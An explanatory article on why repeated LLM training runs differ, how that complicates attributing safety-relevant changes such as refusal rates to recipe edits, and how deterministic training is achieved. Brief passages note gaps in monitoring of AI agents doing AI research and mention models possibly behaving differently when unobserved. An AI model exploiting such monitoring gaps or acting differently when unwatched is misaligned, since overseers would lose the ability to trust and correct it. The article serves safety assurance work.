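# Reproducibility of large training runs and the attribution of effects to changes

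## The argument that carries safety evidence from one model to the next

In machine learning, reproducibility is the degree to which training a model a second time from the same instructions gives the same model. Attribution is tracing a difference between two models to its cause. An engineer who edits an ordinary program can run the old and new versions and attribute any difference in output to the edit, because the old version gives the same output every time. But training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, twice from the same instructions usually produces two somewhat different models, and the biggest training runs cost so much that developers seldom repeat them. When a new model behaves differently from the last one, the developer therefore has only one model from each set of instructions, and has to work out whether the difference came from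 the changed instructions or from chance.

The problem matters for safety because thorough testing is slow. A developer who has tested one model would like to reuse the results for the next, which may differ in only a few respects. The reasoning behind this reuse is called the predecessor argument.

### How a developer trains a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Each training step is similar. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The optimizer, the part of the program that makes these adjustments, also keeps running averages from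 earlier steps and uses them to set the size of the next adjustment. Training a large model takes a great many steps, usually in three stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Developers filter this collection beforehand to remove duplicates, spam and sometimes pages on dangerous subjects. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but this stage does little to make it answer questions helpfully or decline to answer them.

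In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a far smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer worth copying. Some of those answers are refusals of harmful requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers rather than copying fixed ones. A reward signal scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Models learn to refuse mostly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but these stages build on what they learned in pretraining. A model that has seen little text about a hazard may not recognize that a request relates to it.

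The recipe is everything a developer specifies for training: the data, the code, the settings, the reward signals and the order in which they come. A run is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one model. During a run, the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state from which training can resume after a crash. The program also makes many pseudorandom choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, which are determined by a number called the seed. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all chance from training, because the hardware may also add numbers in a varying order, which can change how the sums are rounded. A replicate run is a second run of the same recipe in which only chance differs.

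### Safety cases and assured predecessors

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail, where an operator writes down a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a language model, the top-level claim might be that the public can use it as a general assistant without gaining serious help towards violence. One smaller claim would be that the model refuses harmful requests, and the evidence for it would include test results.

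Those results concern one particular set of weights, and assessors take care to state this limit. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued a risk report, which was reviewed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report and the review make claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor. Anyone who wants to make a claim about the successor must repeat the work or argue from the earlier model to the later one.

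The predecessor argument takes the latter course. It starts from an assured predecessor, an earlier model whose safety case the responsible people have accepted, and has four premises:

1. The earlier model was soundly assured for a property.
2. The list of differences between the two recipes is complete.
3. The effect of those differences on the property lies within a stated margin.
4. Chance does not move the property beyond that margin.

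Conclusion: the new model has the property too.

The stated margin is an equivalence margin: the largest difference that would still count as no relevant change, which the developer fixes before testing anything. Premises 3 and 4 both refer to it, but they concern different quantities, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Write μ(R) for the average value of the property over many runs of a recipe R, and ε for the amount by which one particular run lands above or below that average. Then for the two models

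p(new) − p(old) = [μ(new recipe) − μ(old recipe)] + [ε(new) − ε(old)].

The left side is the realised difference, the gap between two actual models. The first bracket is the recipe-level effect, which is what people usually mean by the effect of a change, and premise 3 limits it. The second bracket is the luck of the two runs, which premise 4 limits. These limits add up, so if each bracket may reach one percentage point, the new model may be two points worse than the old one. The developer has to choose the margin with that sum in mind.

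### One filter, three percentage points

Suppose a developer's assured model refuses 98% of a set of 1,000 harmful requests, and the safety case requires at least 96%. For the next model, the developer changes only the pretraining data filter, so that it removes more pages describing how to make weapons. Nobody expects this to reduce refusals, and the developer sets the margin at one point. Under the predecessor argument, the new model should refuse at least 96% of the requests. The developer tests it anyway and finds that it refuses 95%, which means failures have risen from 20 in 1,000 to 50.

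Several things could explain the gap:

- The filter did it. Along with the instructions, it may have removed pages that explain why the weapons are dangerous, so that the finished model recognises fewer requests as harmful. Premise 3 is then false.
- The two runs had different luck. The old recipe might average 96.5% over many runs, with the assured model a fortunate case at 98% and the new one an unfortunate case at 95%, while the filter has no effect at all. Premise 4 is then false.
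- Something else changed that nobody wrote down. Between the two runs someone may have upgraded a software library, moved the job to other machines or corrected a fault in the reward signal. Premise 2 is then false.
- The assured model never refused 98%. If the grading program counted evasive but usable answers as refusals, the original figure was too high, and premise 1 is false.
- The measurements differ and the models do not. The developer may have replaced the grader between the two tests, or the 1,000 requests may happen to flatter the old model. All four premises could then be true.

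These can combine or hide one another. If a filter raises refusals by one point on average but bad luck lowers them by four, the result is the same 95%. The filter can also introduce luck of its own, because removing pages puts the remaining ones into different batches. The new run then sees a different sequence of data even if the developer keeps the seed.

From the two percentages, it is easy to estimate only the variation that comes from the choice of requests. If the requests are a random sample from some wider population of harmful requests, and the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap (its typical size from sampling alone) is about 0.8 points, so sampling alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of three points. With 100 requests, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and the gap could easily be sampling noise. Neither calculation measures how much replicate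 runs differ, because each recipe has produced only one model.

Refusals are easy to count, so the example can expose a false conclusion. A developer who can measure the property on the new model needs the argument less. Developers need it more when a new measurement takes weeks of expert work, or when no one has a direct test, for example of whether a model would behave differently if it could tell that nobody was watching.

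### Who makes the changes now

Premise 2 requires a complete list of changes, which people can compile most easily when they made the changes themselves. AI systems now make many of the changes. The fullest public figures are self-reported by Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic at more than 80% as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share is based on lines merged to production that Anthropic's tracking could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracking has gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic generators rather than people.

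In a later filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The ten-point difference from the earlier figure may not be a real rise, because the two figures may not count the same thing. The prospectus does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and Anthropic concedes in it that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. The volumes of code are also hard to compare. In June the company reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity; the filing gives an average of more than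 45 times for the third quarter.

A recipe includes more than code, and Business Standard reports that Anthropic's filing also described Claude as increasingly running experiments, generating and processing training data, and automating evaluations and safety audits. In the example, the same system could write the data filter, run the comparison and grade the refusals.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index covering research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90%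 of the work was at the collaboration level or higher, and none that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and its own model, Claude, did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, Claude investigated how each kind of task got done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

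People still supervise, but there is far more activity than they can read. Anthropic acknowledged in June that human code review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. By August, according to company figures cited by Raj, around 30,000 agents were working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. The live monitor is meant to stop dangerous actions, so it would probably let through a well-meant edit to a training script that happens to change a later model's refusals.

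A single setting can have a large effect on a training run. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and that Claude, given a brief prompt, traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. The crashes made the problem obvious, but the engineers would have had much less reason to investigate if the flag had only altered the arithmetic slightly and let the jobs finish.

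METR, an outside organisation, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and concluded in November that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He added that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes it harder for others to check. If this pace continues, developers will have less time to assess each new model and more reason to rely on their assessment of the previous one.

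Whether human oversight can keep up is an open question, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not answer it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public evidence as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Outsiders are even less able to list the differences that premise 2 requires. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

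## Why the same training code gives different weights, and what prevents it

Training a model twice can give "the same" result in three senses. Determinism means that the same computation gives the same bits each time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter, because the bits must also match on different hardware, such as two models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training). Statistical reproducibility is looser than both, requiring only that measured properties, such as a refusal rate, fall in the same known range across runs, even though the weights differ. The first two are easy to confuse, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that a run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still give different bits from an identical run on another model of GPU. Their report describes a small language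 model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could recompute any step.

Premise 4 of the predecessor argument requires only statistical reproducibility, since two models with different weights can both refuse 98% of harmful requests. Stricter kinds of reproducibility matter for attribution because a developer who can repeat the old run exactly can rule out varying arithmetic as the cause of whatever changes after an edit.

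### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store weights and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the hardware rounds the result of nearly every operation to the nearest number it can represent. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078125, so the hardware has to round any result between the two to one of them.

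- Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. The full sum, 1.0043, lies slightly nearer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

The results differ by almost 0.8%, although only the order of the additions changed. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits to bfloat16's 7, both orders give identical bits for these numbers. Greater precision makes such differences smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues show that, even in FP32, the last bits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depend on the order of addition.

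Longer sums have more possible results. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a short program adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders. It gets 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Training a language model consists largely of much longer sums. Each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and the change to each weight is the sum of contributions from every example in the batch.

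A GPU splits the sum of these terms among many small processors and then combines their partial results, rather than adding from left to right. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tree. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions, one after another. Adding them in pairs, and then adding the pairs' sums in pairs, also takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at once. The shape of the tree also determines where each rounding happens. That shape depends on how many threads share the work, how many numbers each thread holds and how the threads are grouped. Programmers usually set these for speed, so a change meant only to make the code run faster can change the result.

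The computation is still deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bitwise identical results every time. Two runs of the same recipe produce different weights only when something changes the order of the additions, the way the hardware rounds, or the inputs.

### What changes between two runs

The clearest case on a single machine is atomic addition. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how a change to each weight would change the error. In the backward pass, many processors may need to add to the same total. Atomic addition lets each processor add its part as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every part is added, but the order depends on which processor finishes first, and that can vary between two runs with the same seed on the same machine.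 A typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The backward pass of attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text uses information from the others, is the only common operation in language models where avoiding atomic additions slows the computation considerably. One widely used implementation avoids them by recomputing some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

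The order can also change because the software runs a different kernel, which is a small GPU program for one operation. Nvidia's library cuBLAS has many kernels for matrix multiplication and selects one based on the matrix sizes and the GPU model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used cuBLAS to run seven test multiplications in FP32 on three Nvidia GPUs, an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave the same bits on all three. When the results from two GPUs differed, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers were different, though never by more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Some pairs of GPUs gave identical results for some of the multiplications, apparently because cuBLAS selected the same kernel for both.

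Autotuning can also make runs of the same code differ on a single machine. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical search on one GPU, the selected version changed for one of nine matrix shapes, because two versions were nearly equal in speed and timing noise changed which one measured faster. Developers are unlikely to think of this search as part of the training recipe, but it can change a run's arithmetic.

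Hardware can round differently even when the order of operations is fixed. To compute a × b + c, a chip can use a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or a separate multiplication and addition, which round twice, and compilers make different choices for different chips. Nvidia does not officially document how its tensor cores, the units that do fast matrix multiplication, round internally, and the rounding differs between generations. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Yang and colleagues add that a driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update can change the bits of the result even if the developer has edited nothing. Under Premise 2, the developer would have to list that update.

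Two runs can also draw different random numbers from the same seed. CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own generator, and Donaghy and colleagues note that the three produce different sequences from one seed. Even on a single Nvidia GPU, the number each thread draws depends on how the software divided the work. If these numbers set the initial weights, the two runs start as different models, which is a much larger difference than a rounding error.

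The order of the data can also change. In a large run, many GPUs work in parallel, each on a share of the batch. Ordinary data-loading software gives each of these workers its own random generator and queue, so changing the number of workers changes the order of the examples. If a machine breaks down and the developer resumes on fewer GPUs, the examples are grouped into different batches from that point on, even though the data and the seed are the same.

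At the end of each step, the machines exchange their updates and average them, which requires another long sum. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, sets the order of addition according to the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Donaghy and colleagues added the same contributions on a single device, and their result was within about one part in 10¹¹ of NCCL's but did not match it bit for bit.

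Finally, a faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike a rounding difference, which is tiny, the error can be of any size. If training is deterministic, an engineer can check a suspect step by recomputing it and comparing the bits. The second computation should use another chip, since a permanently defective one may repeat the error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists debugging hardware and software problems as a main benefit of deterministic training.

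Differences that look like unstable arithmetic can have other causes. Cooper and colleagues found large disagreements between GPUs when they tested one of Meta's Llama models, and traced them to the template that wraps each prompt, which inserts the current date. Tests that ran past midnight had therefore given the model different text. This alone raised the measured divergence by up to 37.6 percentage points on tests that otherwise showed none, and it could have been mistaken for a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the date in all their tests.

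### Batch invariance

An inference engine runs a model to generate text. It groups requests into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects which kernel the engine uses. With many requests, the GPU can keep all its processors busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. With few requests, some processors would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several of them, which changes the order of the additions.

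A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one item has the same bits whatever else is in the batch. Mathematically, matrix multiplication has this property, since no row of the output depends on the other rows of the input, but most fast GPU implementations lack it. An inference engine can therefore be deterministic, giving the same outputs for the same set of requests, and still give a user two different answers to the same question because other people's requests have changed.

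To restore batch invariance, programmers have to use the same order of additions at every batch size. For most operations, one fixed configuration is enough, though it is somewhat slower on small batches. Attention is harder because the sums over a long text have to be split even when the batch is small. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each piece and lets the number of pieces vary. A sum over 1,000 positions then always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many processors are free.

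The laboratory measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the engine always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

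Tiny rounding differences can have this effect because the model often gives two tokens nearly equal probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but in another answer to the same question it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the engine picks a different word, it generates the rest of the answer from different text. Models that reason at length before answering are the most exposed because they produce thousands of tokens, and the top two candidates for any of them may be nearly tied.

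Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights under 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The weights and questions stayed the same, and the temperature was 0. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in bfloat16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per question.

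That nine-point figure needs care because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in FP32. Individual answers were much less stable than this average. The model's texts diverged at some point on over 90% of the MATH500 problems in bfloat16, against 2.2% in FP32. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, saw a similar pattern when they changed only the load on a server. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model gave a different text on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and a different final answer on 33, while its overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

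For a safety case, this generally matters less for average scores than for individual outputs. If the developer in the earlier example had tested the same model on two clusters, its scores over 1,000 requests would probably have differed by a point or less, judging by the results on the larger test sets, though those sets tested mathematics rather than refusals. But a developer who investigates one alarming transcript may find that the model no longer produces it, even though the weights are unchanged.

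Higher precision reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee agreement. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but computes in FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged. Cooper and colleagues used LayerCast when they measured the disagreements between GPUs. The bits still differed on every test multiplication, though usually by too little to change a word. Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions and avoids tensor cores for this work. Its results matched bit for bit on all three GPUs in every test of the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

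### How text generation brings the problem into training

During pretraining, the developer sets the batch size in advance, so a kernel whose results depend on batch size need not give different results in two runs. In reinforcement learning, developers normally generate the model's answers with a fast inference engine, whose batch size varies with its load. A different batch size can change the last bit of a sum, which can be enough to change the model's answer. Two runs with the same seed, prompts and starting weights can therefore train on different answers and rewards.

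A second difficulty is that two programs compute probabilities for the same answer. The inference engine generates the answer and records how probable each token was. The trainer then recomputes those probabilities and uses the ratio of new to old to decide how strongly to adjust the weights. At the first update after sampling, the weights haven't changed, so the ratio should be exactly 1. If the two programs round differently, the ratio differs from 1, and the trainer treats the answer as though a slightly different model had written it. Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary trainer reproduced the engine's probabilities bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

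This mismatch can ruin a run. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model of 8 billion weights on mathematics problems in three ways. Without a correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss spiked near step 318. Training went smoothly with a standard correction, which reweights each token by the probability ratio. It also went smoothly when the engine and the trainer agreed bit for bit, and the measured divergence between them stayed at exactly zero.

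Xin and colleagues report a similar contrast for a smaller model on a training recipe already known to fail in bfloat16. With ordinary software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching bits, the reward reached 0.843 and training was still stable at step 600. Both teams appear to have run each condition once, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance. The mismatch is a likely cause of the collapse, since two groups saw the same collapse with different models and software. Thinking Machines Lab's middle case also shows that a developer can avoid the collapse without matching bits if the trainer corrects for the difference.

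Attribution requires answers to be repeatable as well as stable. Training samples them at random, usually at temperature 1, so the engine must fix the random draws as well as the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues did both, and all 512 answers in their test repeated bit for bit when they changed the other requests in the batch. But in the "deterministic" mode of SGLang, a popular open inference engine, seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. A developer who relies on such a mode should test it under the conditions of the actual run.

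### Determinism on one company's hardware

The simplest remedy is a setting in the training software. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train models, has a deterministic mode that substitutes deterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where none exists. Yang and colleagues point out that this mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. Intel guarantees identical results from its mathematics library only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same, and warns that fixing the instructions can more than halve the library's speed. Such settings suit a small experiment, but a large run depends on custom kernels and on communication among many machines, which must all keep a fixed order too.

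DeepSeek reports having done this for very large models. The bigger of the two in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its engineers wrote kernels that are both deterministic and batch-invariant, with the aim that pretraining, later training and text generation should agree bit for bit. They dealt with each source of varying order separately:

- In the backward pass of attention, the usual method adds results atomically to a shared total. DeepSeek gave each of the GPU's processing units a separate buffer and added a final step that sums the buffers in a fixed order.
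- The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Results from several GPUs used to compete for places in the same buffer. DeepSeek now settles the order of the tokens on each GPU beforehand and keeps the buffers of different GPUs apart.
- cuBLAS cannot provide batch invariance, so the engineers replaced it throughout with their own library, DeepGEMM. In most cases they also gave up split-k, the technique of dividing one long sum among several processors when the batch is small.
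- One multiplication has only 24 output columns and is too slow without splitting. There the GPU writes out each part separately, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

DeepSeek uses two attention kernels for text generation. One computes a whole text on a single processing unit, and the other spreads it over several so that a short final batch of work doesn't leave most of the GPU idle. The second kernel follows the same order of additions as the first, so switching between them changes the speed but not the bits of the result.

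DeepSeek's report describes the performance overhead of these measures as "minimal" and claims that the new matrix multiplication matches or beats standard split-k in most major scenarios. The passage on these kernels gives no figure for the overhead and doesn't describe a second training run to check that the weights were identical. Yang and colleagues summarise the same design but repeat the claim about speed without testing it. The claim is still plausible, since a company is unlikely to accept a large slowdown over 33 trillion tokens, and measurements of other systems with comparable guarantees also support it.

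### A run that anyone can recompute

Gensyn had a harder goal for Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues published in September 2026: any step of its pretraining should give the same bits on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. Getting the same bits requires one convention for everything that differs between chips, and the designers generally adopted the behaviour of the least capable device. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so every device must do the same. Compilers handle fused multiply-adds differently, so the software forbids them. An Nvidia GPU replaces division by a whole number with multiplication by its reciprocal, which can change the last bit, so all devices multiply by the same precomputed reciprocal.

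The designers used a random number generator that computes each value directly from the seed and the value's position in the sequence. No value depends on an earlier one, so the thousandth number is the same whether one processor does all the work or ten thousand share it.

Gensyn treated the training data similarly. The software defines a single data stream for the whole run, using random number generators that depend only on the seed and on the names and sizes of the data sources. It cuts this stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens and assigns a fixed range of windows to each training step. It then divides each step's windows among the GPUs, giving window m to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by the number of GPUs. With 48 GPUs, window 40 goes to GPU 40, and with 32 it goes to GPU 8, but it belongs to the same step either way. Gensyn could therefore lose a machine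 without changing the data used in each step.

The software also combines the GPUs' updates in a fixed pattern. Within each machine, it adds them in ascending order. Between machines, it adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs' sums in pairs. A single computer can later follow the same pattern by doing each GPU's work in turn. At every training step, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state, the updates and the data. If two computations differ by even one bit, their hashes will almost certainly differ. Gensyn published these hashes, along with a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so others can check the run's record.

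Open-1B's reproducible software ran 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times slower on six machines. These figures somewhat understate the slowdown, because Open-1B did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers while the PyTorch version used bfloat16. When Donaghy and colleagues ran both in bfloat16, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one machine, where it used 3.3% of the GPUs' theoretical capacity, against 40.5% for PyTorch. Going by the measured speeds, it was about 8.8 times slower on six machines.

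These comparisons exclude the hashing, which added about six seconds to every step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. In the real run, which used hashing, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch. Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days, and would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed.

Gensyn chose 8-bit integers to recover some speed, but this also altered the model. By the end of training, its loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, differed from that of the bfloat16 version by about 0.2 nats, a noticeable amount when the final loss was about 2.6. A developer who adopts exact reproducibility partway through a series of models may therefore change the training recipe and have to account for the effect of that change too.

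### Why one guarantee costs little and another a great deal

DeepSeek's claim of minimal overhead and Gensyn's slowdown of five times or more apply to different guarantees. The table lists both alongside the measured overhead of batch-invariant text generation.

| System | What gives the same bits | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | Generated text in any batch, on the same type of GPU | 2.1 times | Standard vLLM engine |
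| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention kernel | The same | 1.6 times | Standard vLLM engine |
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, measured by Xin and colleagues | The same | 1.67 to 10.3 times | Each engine's standard settings |
| DETENT, from Xin and colleagues | The same, with settings tuned beforehand | 1.04 to 1.17 times | Each engine's standard settings |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and text generation on the company's own systems | "Minimal", with no figure | Not stated |
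| Open-1B in 8-bit integers, from Donaghy and colleagues | Any training step, on several makes of chip | 5.2 to 6.8 times | PyTorch in bfloat16 |
| Open-1B's software in bfloat16, from Donaghy and colleagues | The same | 8.8 to 12.2 times | PyTorch in bfloat16 |

A company that only wants to repeat its own runs can add numbers in whatever order suits its GPUs, as long as it uses the same order every time. It can also use tensor cores without knowing how they round, since the same chip will round the same way next time. To get the same results across different makes of chip, the software must use an order that every device can follow and arithmetic that every device performs identically. Cooper and colleagues needed agreement only among three generations of Nvidia GPU. They could keep the fused multiply-add, which those GPUs all perform in the same standard way, but they had to give up tensor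 cores. Whole numbers avoid part of this problem, because adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits. That probably helps to explain why Open-1B could use tensor cores for its 8-bit arithmetic and ran about 1.8 times faster with it.

The maturity of the kernels matters at least as much, judging by the table's four rows on text generation. All four describe roughly the same guarantee, but the slowdown ranges from 4% to more than tenfold. The built-in modes of the two engines use a single conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the results only through the rules that select a kernel. Their software analyses those rules, finds the few values that depend on the batch and fixes them at settings that suit the expected traffic. Generation is slower if the actual traffic differs.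 In the worst case they measured, one kind of work took 4.17 times as long under settings tuned for another.

A fixed order of addition need not be slow. Yang and colleagues argue that enforcing a balanced tree gives up no parallel work in principle, because such a tree has the fewest possible rounds of addition. When they built this into a compiler, 19 of 27 test kernels ran within 10% of the unconstrained speed, and five were faster. Gensyn's engineers expect to remove nearly all of the hashing delay by computing hashes on the GPU instead of the host processor. Open-1B's slowdown seems likely to shrink with further work, though perhaps not to DeepSeek's level as long as the guarantee covers every make of chip.

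The network also affects the ratio. The machines that trained Open-1B had a slow connection between them, which slowed the faster PyTorch version more than the reproducible one. This is largely why the ratio fell from 6.8 on one machine to 5.2 on six. On a better network, it might have fallen less.

### What a developer can test by replaying a run

Replay means re-executing part of a recorded run from a checkpoint. Engineering problems split the training of Open-1B into seven segments, each restarted from the latest checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and Gensyn compared the hashes from both executions to confirm that the restart had changed nothing. Without exact repetition, an engineer can only check that the loss looks about right after a restart. A wrongly restored optimizer or a shifted data stream might pass that check and still produce a different final model.

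Replay also helps to explain sudden disturbances. During Open-1B's training, two batches produced updates so large that a safeguard skipped the next five steps each time, once near step 1,782 and once near step 43,737. Such a jump could come from strange data, from the state of the weights at that moment, from the two together, or from a faulty chip. An engineer can separate these explanations in three replays:

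1. Recompute the step from the nearest checkpoint on a different GPU. If the jump disappears, the hardware or the restart is the likely culprit.
2. Feed the same batch to a checkpoint from another part of the run. If the jump follows the batch, the data alone can cause it.
3. Feed ordinary batches to the original weights. If these also produce a jump, the weights were already in an unstable state.

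If the jump occurs only with the original pairing of batch and weights, neither is sufficient alone, and deleting the batch from the recipe would mistake a coincidence for bad data. The first replay depends on determinism, because without it a jump might fail to recur only because the arithmetic differed slightly. *DeepSeek-V4* says more generally that determinism makes it easier to find the numerical causes of loss spikes.

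Gensyn's engineers applied similar reasoning to a worse problem in an earlier attempt. After about 2,000 steps, the updates to the first part of the model had grown to more than 1,000 on a measure that was typically near 0.13 in the finished run. The engineers replaced the attention kernel, the attention pattern, the fixed order of additions, the data sampler and the learning rate one at a time, but the problem persisted. It disappeared when they replaced the 8-bit layers with bfloat16 ones, which suggested that the rule for converting weights to 8 bits was the cause. They changed the rule, and the instability did not return. An effect this large would have been visible on any hardware, but the fixed data order helped by ruling out the possibility that a change had only avoided an unlucky batch.

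Another of their repairs supports a weaker conclusion. In one run the updates grew slowly from about step 25,000, and the team found that an attention kernel was returning zeros instead of small numbers. They corrected the kernel and, as a precaution, also removed a related adjustable setting from the model. The growth stopped, but because they made both changes between the runs they compared, even exact arithmetic can't show whether correcting the kernel would have been enough.

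Determinism also doesn't show whether a run was lucky, because repeating the run with the same seed reproduces the same luck, the ε of the first section. The developer with the new data filter could rerun the old recipe ten times with the same seed on deterministic software and find 98% refusals every time, even if other seeds would have averaged 96.5%. The new run would still have its own ε, even if it were deterministic too. To estimate how large these terms are, the developer has to vary the seed.

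## How small differences grow during training

Training the old and new recipes with the same seed doesn't reliably remove luck from the comparison. On deterministic software, both runs start from identical weights and draw identical random numbers. But ε(old) and ε(new) cancel and leave the effect of the filter only if the two runs stay close together, and runs that diverge early in pretraining generally don't. The first batch that the new filter alters gives a slightly different update. Every later update then starts from different weights, and training can enlarge the difference whether or not the edit has anything to do with refusals.

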